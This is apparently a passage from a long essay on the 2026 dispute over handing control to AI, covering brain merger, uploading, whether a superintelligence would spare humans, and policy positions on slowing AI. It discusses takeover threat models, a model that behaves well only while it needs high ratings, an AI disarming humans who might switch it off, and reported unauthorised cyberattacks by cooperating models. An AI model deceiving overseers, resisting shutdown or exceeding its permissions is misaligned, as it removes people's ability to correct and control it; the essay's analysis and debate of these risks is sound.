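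A better interface closes only part of the gap. If reading and typing took up half of the human's hour and an implant eliminated both, the job would still take 36 minutes. Buterin's move from seconds to milliseconds speeds up communication between person and machine, but the person spends most of the remaining time deciding. The e/acc founders expect competition to favour "higher forms of intelligence", and by that standard it would favour removing the person.

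Bashkansky's description of a morning in 2027 suggests how this could happen without anybody objecting. She looks over results while wearing a band around her head. Software infers what she would want from her vague confusion and annoyance, and sends instructions to an AI agent every ten seconds. While she makes coffee, with her mind mostly empty, the agent decides to update one of her charts. She finds this delightful, and it may well be, but she is choosing less and less of what happens.

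Jiang explains that the brain prepares words people never say and actions they never take, so a signal that software can read counts as a person's own decision only once they recognise and approve it. An automatic "send" setting saves time by skipping that approval. Buterin calls merger safe because humans would take part in each decision, but with this setting they would take part only in the sense that the machine had read signals from their brains.

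Supporters of merger can reply that the human part decides what the system is for, so it doesn't need to be fast. A company that finishes eleven times sooner gains nothing if it makes something nobody wanted. This is a good reason to keep people setting goals, but it doesn't require a person at every step. An owner doesn't need a brain implant to state a goal once and let the machine carry it out.

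People who merge with AI could also upgrade their human part, with artificial neurons or by uploading it, which would answer the objection that it would be too slow to keep pace. But people under pressure to compete would have to keep upgrading, and each time they would have a reason to cut whatever was slowest, perhaps including doubt, grief and the habit of changing one's mind. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Someone who gets an implant to keep their job may not gain much agency.

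A law could protect the human part of a merged system by requiring a person to approve important decisions, but it would have to apply everywhere, as Buterin's liability rules would. A law that strong could also protect people who had not merged with AI.

### Whether a copy is the same person

Uploading would remove the bottleneck most completely, since a computer could run the mind faster than a brain can. It also raises the most doubt about whether the person survives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records the exact state of all your cells while destroying your body, then radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy of you from new matter. The copy remembers stepping into the machine on Earth and is certain that it has travelled.

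Parfit then imagined an improved scanner that records your body without destroying it, so you walk out of the booth on Earth and can talk to the copy on Mars. But the scanner has damaged your heart, and you will die in a few days. The copy tries to console you by promising to love your family and finish your work.

Most people feel that in this second case they are about to die, even if the copy does well. But the copy is no different from the one in the first case. If it isn't you while you are still alive on Earth, it is hard to see how destroying you would turn it into you. Scanning a brain destructively and running the copy in a data centre would raise the same problem.

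Parfit agreed that in the second case the copy is somebody else, but he didn't think that mattered much. He thought people should care about whether someone in the future will have their memories, intentions and character, connected to them in the right way, and he accepted that a scanner could provide that connection. In his view, having a copy was about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, people who upload lose little, though most people in the booth on Earth would still want treatment for their heart.

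Gradually replacing the brain with artificial parts seems less frightening than replacing it all at once, but it doesn't guarantee that the person survives. The brain already replaces most of its own molecules over time, and people don't regard this as a loss. Yet dementia is also gradual, and it can destroy much of what makes someone who they are. The artificial parts would have to preserve whatever that is, and if it includes conscious experience, nobody knows how to check that the parts produce it.

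These doubts matter most to camps that want living people to survive. For a posthumanist who wants the future to contain valuable minds, a conscious copy is as good as the original. The doubts are a bigger problem for Buterin, because he values people who run their own lives, and those people would be dead if their copies were new people. An interface that leaves the brain in place avoids this risk, but it also keeps a slow human part that competitors could do without.

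Uploading someone might not show whether people survive the process either. The first uploaded copy would probably report that it had worked, because it would remember lying down for the scan and then waking up, but it would report the same thing even if the original person had died during the scan.

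## Whether AI would keep humans, and whether being kept is enough

People who couldn't merge with AI, or didn't want to, would depend on how a superintelligence treated them. It might let them die, or it might keep them alive and comfortable while making every important decision itself. Some people would settle for the second outcome, and others would consider it a disaster.

### Why a superintelligence might spare people

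The most hopeful reason an AI might keep humans is that its developers had trained it to care about them. Developers already train AI models to be kind and helpful, and most of the time the models are. But developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and they see it while people can still correct the model. A model that has learned only to get high ratings will act much like one that cares about people for as long as it needs those ratings. Even an AI that did care about people could harm them, just as humans are fond of dogs but have bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

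Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that it matters more for AIs to share our laws than our values. AIs would need property rights and contracts to deal with one another, and if they robbed humans, weaker AIs would have reason to fear being next. Most retired people couldn't defend their savings by force, yet they usually keep them. Even if people kept only 1 percent of an economy that grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich as they are now.

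However, strong groups have often upheld property law among themselves while taking land from outsiders. English settlers in North America went to court over the boundaries of farms on land recently taken from Native Americans. AIs could easily tell humans from other AIs, so they could rob humans without making any AI feel less safe.

Trade protects people only while their work is worth more than it costs to support them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had made most of the animals' work worth less than their feed. People have property and votes, which horses did not, so they would start from a better position, provided they kept both.

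### The price of sunlight

Humans would also be very cheap to keep. The Sun's light spreads out in all directions, and by the time it has travelled the 150 million kilometres to Earth, it covers an enormous sphere. The Earth, with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a tiny disc of it:

(6,371 / 149,600,000)² / 4 ≈ 1 / 2,200,000,000

The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A civilisation that left the Earth this share and collected the rest would give up, each year, the energy the Sun emits in about a seventieth of a second.

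But an AI that needed only a tiny fraction of its resources to keep humans would still have to want them around at least a little. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2024 that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and that Arnault wouldn't give you $77 merely because he could afford it.

Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might spare the Earth if it gave even a billionth of its concern to leaving existing creatures alone. This is a serious argument, because an AI that learned from human writing might well pick up some such concern. But it might equally pick up a faint interest in humans as specimens, or in improving them. And an AI that only wanted the species to continue could achieve that with much less energy than the Earth receives from the sun. Forty thousand people, the highest of the estimates Torres gives for a viable population, would use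 about as much energy as one medium-sized power station produces, even if they lived like Americans. The low resource requirement is therefore a better reason to expect *Homo sapiens* to survive than to expect the people now alive to survive.

The sunlight figure also depends on the AI already being able to use the Sun's entire output. It would start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are. People use about a third of the planet's land for farming, so an AI confined to Earth would give up far more than one part in two billion by leaving them alone.

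Heat could kill people even if the AI took no farmland. Nearly all of the 20 trillion watts humanity uses ends up as heat. If an AI economy doubled power use every year, it would use almost 1,300 trillion watts after six years. The waste heat would then warm the Earth about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air, unless the power came from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. After 13 years, the waste heat would roughly match the sunlight reaching the planet.

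An AI that cared about people would move its industry into space and put up with the delay. If it cared only slightly and was racing a rival, it might not. It might also consider people dangerous for a while, since they could try to switch it off or build a competitor. It could prevent that without killing them by taking away their computers and weapons, and it could still look after them very well.

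### Labradors and the Culture

Elon Musk has compared future humans to pets for over a decade. In 2015 he feared that people would end up as an AI's Labrador. In *AI*, the first of three newsletter essays on handover, Parekh (2026) places him among those now resigned to it. In the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) notes that Musk recently repeated the phrase "like pet Labradors" while still backing technology to amplify the human brain.

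Choosing a Labrador for the comparison makes being kept sound better than it is, because most people picture Labradors as happy and well fed. Many are, but the owner decides where the dog lives, whether it has puppies and when the vet puts it down, and the dog can do nothing about decisions it dislikes.

According to Parekh, Musk thinks the best picture of an AI future is the kinder one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, and Dario Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. Banks's humans have far more freedom than a Labrador. They can leave, for instance, as a large faction did when the Culture went to war.

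But they can leave only because the Minds allow it, since no human could outrun a Mind that objected. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. By this standard the people of the Culture are unfree, however pleasant their lives, though someone who counts only actual interference would call them some of the freest people in fiction.

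Pettit's standard allows some kinds of dependence. A patient under anaesthetic is at the surgeon's mercy, but only until waking, and the surgeon answers to a hospital and a court. The Minds answer only to one another, so humans who depend on them have no one else to appeal to. Buterin's objection to living as pets makes most sense as a complaint about this kind of dependence.

The writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, also worries about what kept people would achieve. A friend who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue* prompted Anthropic's model Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the game, and had a world record within days. Zhou's reaction was "I don't want this". People still enjoy running although cars are faster, so kept humans could still have contests and crafts by leaving the machines out. But it would be harder to find anything that one person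 needed another to do.

### How the dispute began

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began arguing in public about whether humans should deliberately hand over control to AI. Scott Alexander's October essay "Against Against Handover" supplied much of the vocabulary. He defined "successionism" as the view that AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, which he thought almost everyone in AI safety opposed. He found "handoverism" plausible, by which he meant the view that humans should still put their own interests first but might serve them best by putting aligned AIs in charge.

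Alexander described five versions, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" alludes to Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's principles and several times removed elected governments. A "night-watchman state" prevents violence and fraud but otherwise leaves people alone. The differences matter because an AI president that voters could dismiss would not have lasting control, and an AI that only stopped murders might leave people more freedom than many governments do now.

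Alexander appears to prefer the last of these. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Much depends on whether the AI is benevolent, and Ruxandra Teslo wonders how anyone could establish that. Even if they could, the AI might decide that people do best when they run their own affairs, and give most of the power back. Alexander could say that this answers his critics, since a benevolent AI would leave people whatever self-rule was good for them. The critics could reply that people would then govern themselves only with the AI's permission, like the citizens of the Culture.

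Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, attacked the idea of handing control to AI in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would run companies and governments, less because people thought this good than because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". He despised this consensus and hoped people would use AI to become "a man expanded".

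Ball also gave a reason to doubt that this outcome is inevitable. He argued that if you had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point against anyone who was sure displacement would be quick. But employment is a poor measure of control, because a manager who approves whatever the AI recommends still has a job. Ball conceded that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, many principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

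Teslo's *Handing over humanity* followed on 11 November. She found that even the happy futures people described to her gave humans no say in where their civilisation was going. She couldn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of a handover.

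On 18 November OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay Ball had adapted from the lecture. An author's note presents the essay as his own view and not necessarily the company's. By then the dispute was also becoming one between companies, and Axios soon said so explicitly.

### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to her sources, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

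The comparison supports using better machines, but it leaves out what happens when they turn out worse than expected. A regulator can recall a faulty car, and its owner can buy another. People who had given AI lasting control over society could not recall it, so they would need much stronger evidence beforehand than a driver does.

Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with quite different implications. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could mean little more than letting it drive cars. The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might lead research and give orders to human scientists. He came closest to describing a form of government in his essay *Machines of Loving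 Grace*, from the same year. There he imagined one possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on principles derived from human values.

A slide described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide is weak evidence of what Amodei believes now. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

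Rival executives had been criticising handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a New York Times conference in November, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

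Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished governing society, which he would not give to AI, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

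In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also complains that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. He has a point, since Meta and OpenAI are also building AI that does more and more without supervision. But a company's products do not show whether its chief executive would welcome a handover to AI.

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. Taking a driverless taxi doesn't give up self-government, but letting an AI write the constitution without a vote does. Most government work falls in between. An AI might assess one person's disability claim, then all such claims, then advise on the rules for them and on the budget. It might do each of these tasks better than officials do. Eventually ministers might be signing documents they could neither improve nor safely refuse, even though parliament had never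 voted to hand over control.

So it would help to know who can still refuse what the AI proposes. Ministers still govern if they can reject the AI's budget and have enough independent advice to write another, no matter how much of the work the AI does. Amodei seems to recognise this, because he also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including letting it develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

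Connor Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial. He thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. One of them is presumably Tom Brown, a co-founder who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz, who also opposes handover, thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Both could be right about what Amodei has written, because a person can reject handover and still favour policies that lead to it. Amodei's remark about AI distributing resources is hard to reconcile with his denial, but he offered it as one of many possibilities in an essay.

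### No plan

On 4 December Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that the companies' opposition to handover had little substance. Most of their leaders know that the public doesn't want it, he wrote, but they have nothing better to offer. Every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last.

Mowshowitz considers a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires the attempt but points out that it would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present path.

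Parekh instead expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, so that no single system rules. People already use lawyers in much this way. Clients know less law than their lawyers but stay in charge because they can understand the advice and hire somebody else. Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then still fire an AI, but they would understand its replacement no better.

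Zhou wouldn't trust any single power, human or artificial. In his view, every person, group or AI is a coalition of competing wills, so a ruler that claims to serve everyone's interests will always leave somebody permanently on the losing side. This is a good argument against Alexander's godlike AI, but it doesn't show how people would protect their interests among many AIs, each much more capable than they are.

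Mowshowitz may have missed a workable plan, and he says he would welcome one. But he is right that Altman and Wang, who dislike handover while their companies work towards superintelligence, need to explain what would stop a human government from depending on systems it could no longer overrule. Anyone who uses the lack of a plan as an argument for handover also needs to explain first why people must build superintelligence now.

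### Who is on which side

Many of handover's defenders come from AI safety, the field that accelerationists usually treat as the opposition. Alexander has spent years writing about the danger that AI will kill everyone. Williams reports that handover is also mainstream among effective altruists, who have funded and staffed much of AI safety. People who expect superintelligence to be far more powerful than humans will want above all to make it trustworthy, and once they believe they have succeeded, continuing to overrule it can seem pointless.

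The critics are just as mixed, including Mowshowitz, who is not an accelerationist, and executives who are trying to build superintelligence. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has also disowned the consensus Ball described.

Investors have mostly been hostile. On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted that everyone thinking about AI should become familiar with the word "handoverism". The post had 136,000 views when Parekh reproduced it. Parekh's hope for billions of AIs is a typical market answer, and is close to Andreessen's belief that machines will work for us.

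The e/acc founders' principles have conflicting implications. Verdon is horrified by the idea of a world government with one all-powerful AI, so he could hardly accept Alexander's godlike version. But he objects to the concentration of power, and a parliament of many competing AIs might meet that objection even if no human had a seat.

The OpenAI employee roon, whose case about a single replicator was awkward for Verdon, also made an argument that suits e/acc. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle". But he thinks that for decades nothing has predicted an organisation's success better than betting on machines, and that organisations of every kind end up handing more of themselves over to them. If he is right, everyone could oppose handoff and it could still happen gradually. However, he was describing a competitive pressure, and laws often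 restrain such pressures, as child labour laws did when factories could cut costs by employing children.

The labels are little help in telling who supports racing to build AI. Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers to worry about AI risk, wants the more careful AI companies to race ahead, make their systems safer and release them at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term d/acc, attacks this position in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) and is very uncomfortable with this form of racing.

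### How many people want a handover

Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 percent support in the AI safety community is only one person's impression. According to Parekh, Teslo was counting people outside the AI companies who hold some version of the view. She also said their attitudes ranged from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to accepting one in order to avoid something worse, so the figure may include people who would prefer an alternative.

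Ball told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who held it thought it was good. Teslo had a similar impression, though both may have formed it among people who like to talk about superintelligence.

The public seems much less keen. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular, and Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, mentions a recent poll in which a large majority would reject a blissful life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. That suggests people want more than comfort. But few people like to think of themselves as pets, and some who rejected that life might accept an AI that ran the health service and the power grid very well. A pollster could find out more by asking whether people would accept an AI government they could vote out, and then one they couldn't.

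## How far the split explains disagreements over policy

Someone who would be content with a future run by AI has less reason to make sacrifices to delay AI than someone who would hate that future. How much this difference should affect policy depends on facts about AI as well as on values, and a little algebra helps separate the two.

### When values should change the answer

Let a good human future be worth 1, and a future containing only AI be worth s. For someone who thinks nothing of value would remain without humans, s is 0. For someone who thinks machines would do nearly as well, it might be 0.9. An AI takeover therefore loses 1 − s. Suppose that slowing AI down cuts the chance of a takeover by D, and that it costs c in cures and wealth that arrive late. Delay is worth it when

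D × (1 − s) > c

Suppose delay loses 0.02, or 2 percent of the value of a good human future. If it lowers the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points, D is 0.10. Someone with s at 0 then gains 0.10 from delay and should favor it, while someone with s at 0.9 gains only 0.01 and should not. If delay lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, even the person with s at 0 gains just 0.005, so neither should favor it.

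With these numbers, values affect the policy views only of people who accept that delay would reduce the risk by more than two percentage points. The earlier calculation about living people uses the same model, with s set to 0 and c set to 0.0073, the share of living people who die each year.

Extreme values of s are exceptions. Someone who expects the machines to suffer terribly could set s at −4, and would accept delay in exchange for cutting the risk of takeover by half a percentage point, since 0.005 × 5 is 0.025. Someone who puts s above 1 would want a takeover to come sooner even if delay had no downside.

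D can also be negative. If careful developers slow down and reckless ones don't, delay might raise the chance of a disastrous takeover by, say, three percentage points. Besides what they lose by waiting, someone with s at 0 would lose 0.03 and someone with s at 0.9 would lose only 0.003, so the people most attached to humanity would have the most reason to hurry.

The model is too simple in one important way, because s depends on which AI takes over. Suppose the chance of a takeover without delay is p, a rushed successor would be worth s₀, and a carefully built one s₁. Delay then gains

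D × (1 − s₀) + (p − D) × (s₁ − s₀)

The term after the plus sign is the improvement in the successor's value multiplied by the chance that it takes over anyway. If p is 0.5, D is 0.005, and care raises the successor's value from 0.5 to 0.6, the gain from delay is about 0.05, almost all of it from the better successor. Even someone who thinks succession is certain and welcome can therefore want to slow down.

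### Where people stand

The table compares the outcomes six people want with the policies they support. Open weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, published so that anyone can run the model. A dash means that the person's statements discussed here don't settle the question.

| Person | Who should inherit the future | Slowdown | Open weights | Limits on computing power | Regulation |
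|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Whatever grows intelligence most | Against | For | Against for now | None for now, perhaps broad rules later |
| Andreessen | Humans, in charge | Against | For | Against | Existing laws |
| Buterin | Humans, in charge | For a few years, if feasible | For | For in an emergency | Liability first |
| Sutton | AI or augmented humans | Against central control | — | Against central control | Decentralised cooperation |
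| Faggella | A worthy AI | — | — | — | International governance |
| Musk | Unclear | For, in 2023 and 2026 | Has released some | — | Backed a California safety bill in 2024 |

Values alone don't settle policy. Andreessen and Buterin have similar entries in the second column, where s is low for both, but not in the rest. They disagree mainly about D. Andreessen denies that AI will have goals of its own, so he sees almost no takeover risk for delay to reduce. In his June 2023 essay he also names China's winning the race for AI as the greatest danger, which would make D negative. If he came to share Buterin's view of the risk, his own values would commit him to some delay. He calls it a form of murder to block an AI that would save lives, so he could hardly ignore a ten-point cut in the chance of everyone dying.

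People who agree about both values and danger can still disagree about the remedy. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to halt construction of AI data centres. Basu's (2026) *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* reports Buterin's objection that limits on large facilities could hurt smaller, decentralised ones. Buterin preferred his own plan for an emergency cut in computing power. Yet Unchained's *Vitalik Calls for a Slower, Safer Path for AI* reports that he argued against the race to AGI.

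Andreessen and Verdon favor nearly the same policies but have different values. Andreessen wants a human population of 50 billion. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that when someone on Twitter asked Verdon in 2022 whether preserving "the light of consciousness" required the consciousness to be human, he confirmed that it didn't. He added that he was personally working on moving it into inorganic matter.

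E/acc supporters are split in the same way. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his profile and, as Vox reports, invested in Verdon's company. But he has written that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots, and that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs.

The coalition holds together because its members all think that slowing down would achieve little or make things worse. Verdon worries that less scrupulous developers would pull ahead while others build safeguards, according to a summary of his case against Buterin published by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Andreessen has a similar fear about China. Good evidence that a slowdown would cut the risk by ten percentage points should split them. Andreessen would then have a strong reason to change his mind, while Verdon would not if he rated the likely successor at 0.9. But Verdon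 doesn't rate every successor that highly, and he might well accept a delay that prevented the single all-powerful AI he dreads.

Someone can support slowing AI development because they think it will speed up progress overall. Venkatesh Rao, a consultant and essayist, takes this position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), summing it up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In the model, this makes c negative, because a pause that prevents a disaster or a public backlash brings the benefits of AI sooner. Anyone who believed this would support pacing, whether they cared about people or only about intelligence.

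### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella would both welcome an AI successor, but they disagree about who should govern its arrival. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton compares the politics of AI to the politics of people. He thinks that in both cases we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and look for decentralised cooperation. A compulsory pause or a cap on computing power would be this kind of control.

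Sutton's comparison has some merit, since governments have often used safety as an excuse for controlling people. But people can live together without a central ruler partly because none of them is strong enough to defeat all the others, and a superintelligence might be that strong. Sutton's principle doesn't depend on wanting AI to take over. Bayeslord reached a similar view out of fear of worldwide surveillance, and someone devoted to human survival could hold it for the same reason.

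Sutton's belief in succession gives him less reason to make exceptions to his opposition to central control. Someone who generally opposes central control might still accept it to prevent the end of humanity, as many opponents of censorship accept secrecy about how to build nuclear weapons. Sutton thinks people should greet succession "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", so he is less likely to think it justifies emergency powers.

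Faggella, by contrast, favours international governance. In his essay *The International Governance of AI*, he argues that countries will either unite around a shared direction for intelligence beyond the human level or fight over it. This fits his view that most possible successors would be unworthy. If companies race, whichever AI they finish first will win, and there is no reason to expect it to be conscious or good.

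Faggella also devised a grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, that separates the goal from how to govern progress toward it. The goal ranges from preserving humanity to moving far beyond it, and governance ranges from central control to openness. The grid therefore allows for successionists who want strict control and preservationists who want openness. It doesn't show how many people hold each combination, but Sutton and Faggella are evidence that people who want a successor can favor different policies.

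Sutton and Faggella disagree about policy because they differ on whether governance can improve humanity's successor. Sutton expects decentralised cooperation to produce better results than fearful officials would. Faggella's position requires governments to agree on what a worthy successor is, or at least on which machines aren't worthy, even though there is no accepted test for consciousness.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

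On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress would "still seem fast", but he acknowledged that waiting does harm. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In the model's terms, he thinks c is high but D(1 − s) is higher.

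His estimate of the risk had changed because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that he worried self-improving AI systems could advance beyond their makers' control, and that he cited unauthorised cyberattacks by OpenAI models working together. He also warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of similar agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

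Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed the call the same day. President Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China, Wright reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the opposite advice at a San Francisco conference where Amodei also spoke: "Run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

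The split over human survival explains very little of this dispute, at least as people argued it in public. None of these statements depended on whether AI should replace humanity. Amodei listed benefits for people, such as cures and freedom. Trump complained about China, and Huang commented on pace. Two people who want AI to serve Americans can still disagree about whether a slowdown would protect Americans or give China the lead.

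Employees had already made a more limited request than their bosses did. In July, 1,171 people working at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but didn't ask it to do so immediately.

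The signatories agreed that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" without specifying what kinds of beings would live in it. This makes it easier for people with different values to sign, so it is harder to infer a signer's values. For example, someone who wanted a worthy successor to humanity would have good reason to want the same tools.

By December, Amodei had made a more definite proposal in a second essay, calling for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Parekh reports that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally. Amodei and Huang had also disagreed all year over China and open-source AI.

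Values matter more when the proposal is a permanent ban. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which Scott Alexander wanted to give scientists time to solve alignment but thought that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". A permanent ban gives up whatever superintelligence might have added to the future. That could be nearly everything to someone who hopes to live for centuries among the stars, while someone content with a life much like today's might hardly miss it. These two people could both support a five-year pause but disagree about extending it.

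### Larry Page and the founding of OpenAI

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in 2012 Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis that a colony on Mars would keep humanity going if a catastrophe struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Musk had not thought of this and was left speechless.

Musk took his worry to Google co-founder Larry Page, at whose house he often stayed, but Page was much less concerned. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, they argued in front of other guests at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, even in consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page called him a "speciesist", and Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human.

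Isaacson places the party in 2013, while Vox dates the accusation to 2015. Both dates could be right, because the friends argued about AI more than once. The date matters a little because Page's company, Google, bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in January 2014. If the quarrel came first, Musk already knew Page's views when Google acquired the leading AI laboratory.

The fullest statement of Page's position is also second-hand. It comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue and summarised Page's view in his book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's wording, digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free. Truthdig quotes these words as Page's own. Tegmark and Musk agree on the gist, so Page probably did say something of the kind. Neither account shows whether he would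 have accepted every kind of machine, or what he would have said about people who didn't want to make way for one.

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Years later, after he had also fallen out with OpenAI, he said that it exists because of his arguments with Page, and that being called a speciesist was the last straw. Emails released in his lawsuit against the company are better evidence of what the founders were thinking. In May 2015, Altman wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

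The later emails are also mostly about power. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In 2017 two other founders reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that his own plan for OpenAI could make him a dictator. Page's views may have sharpened Musk's fear, since a monopoly would be more frightening in the hands of someone who welcomed humanity's replacement. But a rival who loved humanity would also have been frightening if he wanted to rule it.

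Page and Musk disagreed almost completely about s, yet both paid for laboratories trying to build human-level AI. Altman's email explains why Musk did. If AI is coming whatever Musk does, his restraint achieves nothing, so D is zero, and he can influence only which AI arrives. Anyone else who distrusts the current leader can reason the same way. Musk later came to distrust OpenAI, sued it and founded a rival company, xAI. His attachment to humanity gave him a reason to oppose Page, but it led him to add competitors to the race he feared.

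### Musk and the bootloader

Musk's prediction about succession by AI stayed the same from 2014 to 2026, but his tone went from regret to neutrality to approval. On 3 August 2014 he wrote that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a boot loader. On 5 October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

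Elon Musk's policy positions in 2023 don't follow the split over whether human survival matters. In March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he registered xAI the same month. Late that year he posted that the real battle was "between the extinctionists and the humanists", and counted himself among the humanists.

In August 2026, Musk gave a reason why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his reason impossible to follow. On 12 September, Musk supported Amodei's slowdown. The "success condition" post came 23 days later.

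Many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacing humans. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed his real views. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk was claiming that people were building a successor species. Ball added that Musk had recently suggested AI models might matter morally, and asked in a thread that tagged Andreessen whether Musk was right.

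International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could* (2026) gives a milder interpretation, in which Musk recast his old warning so that an outcome he already expected could count as a success, while he continued to stress the risks of AI.

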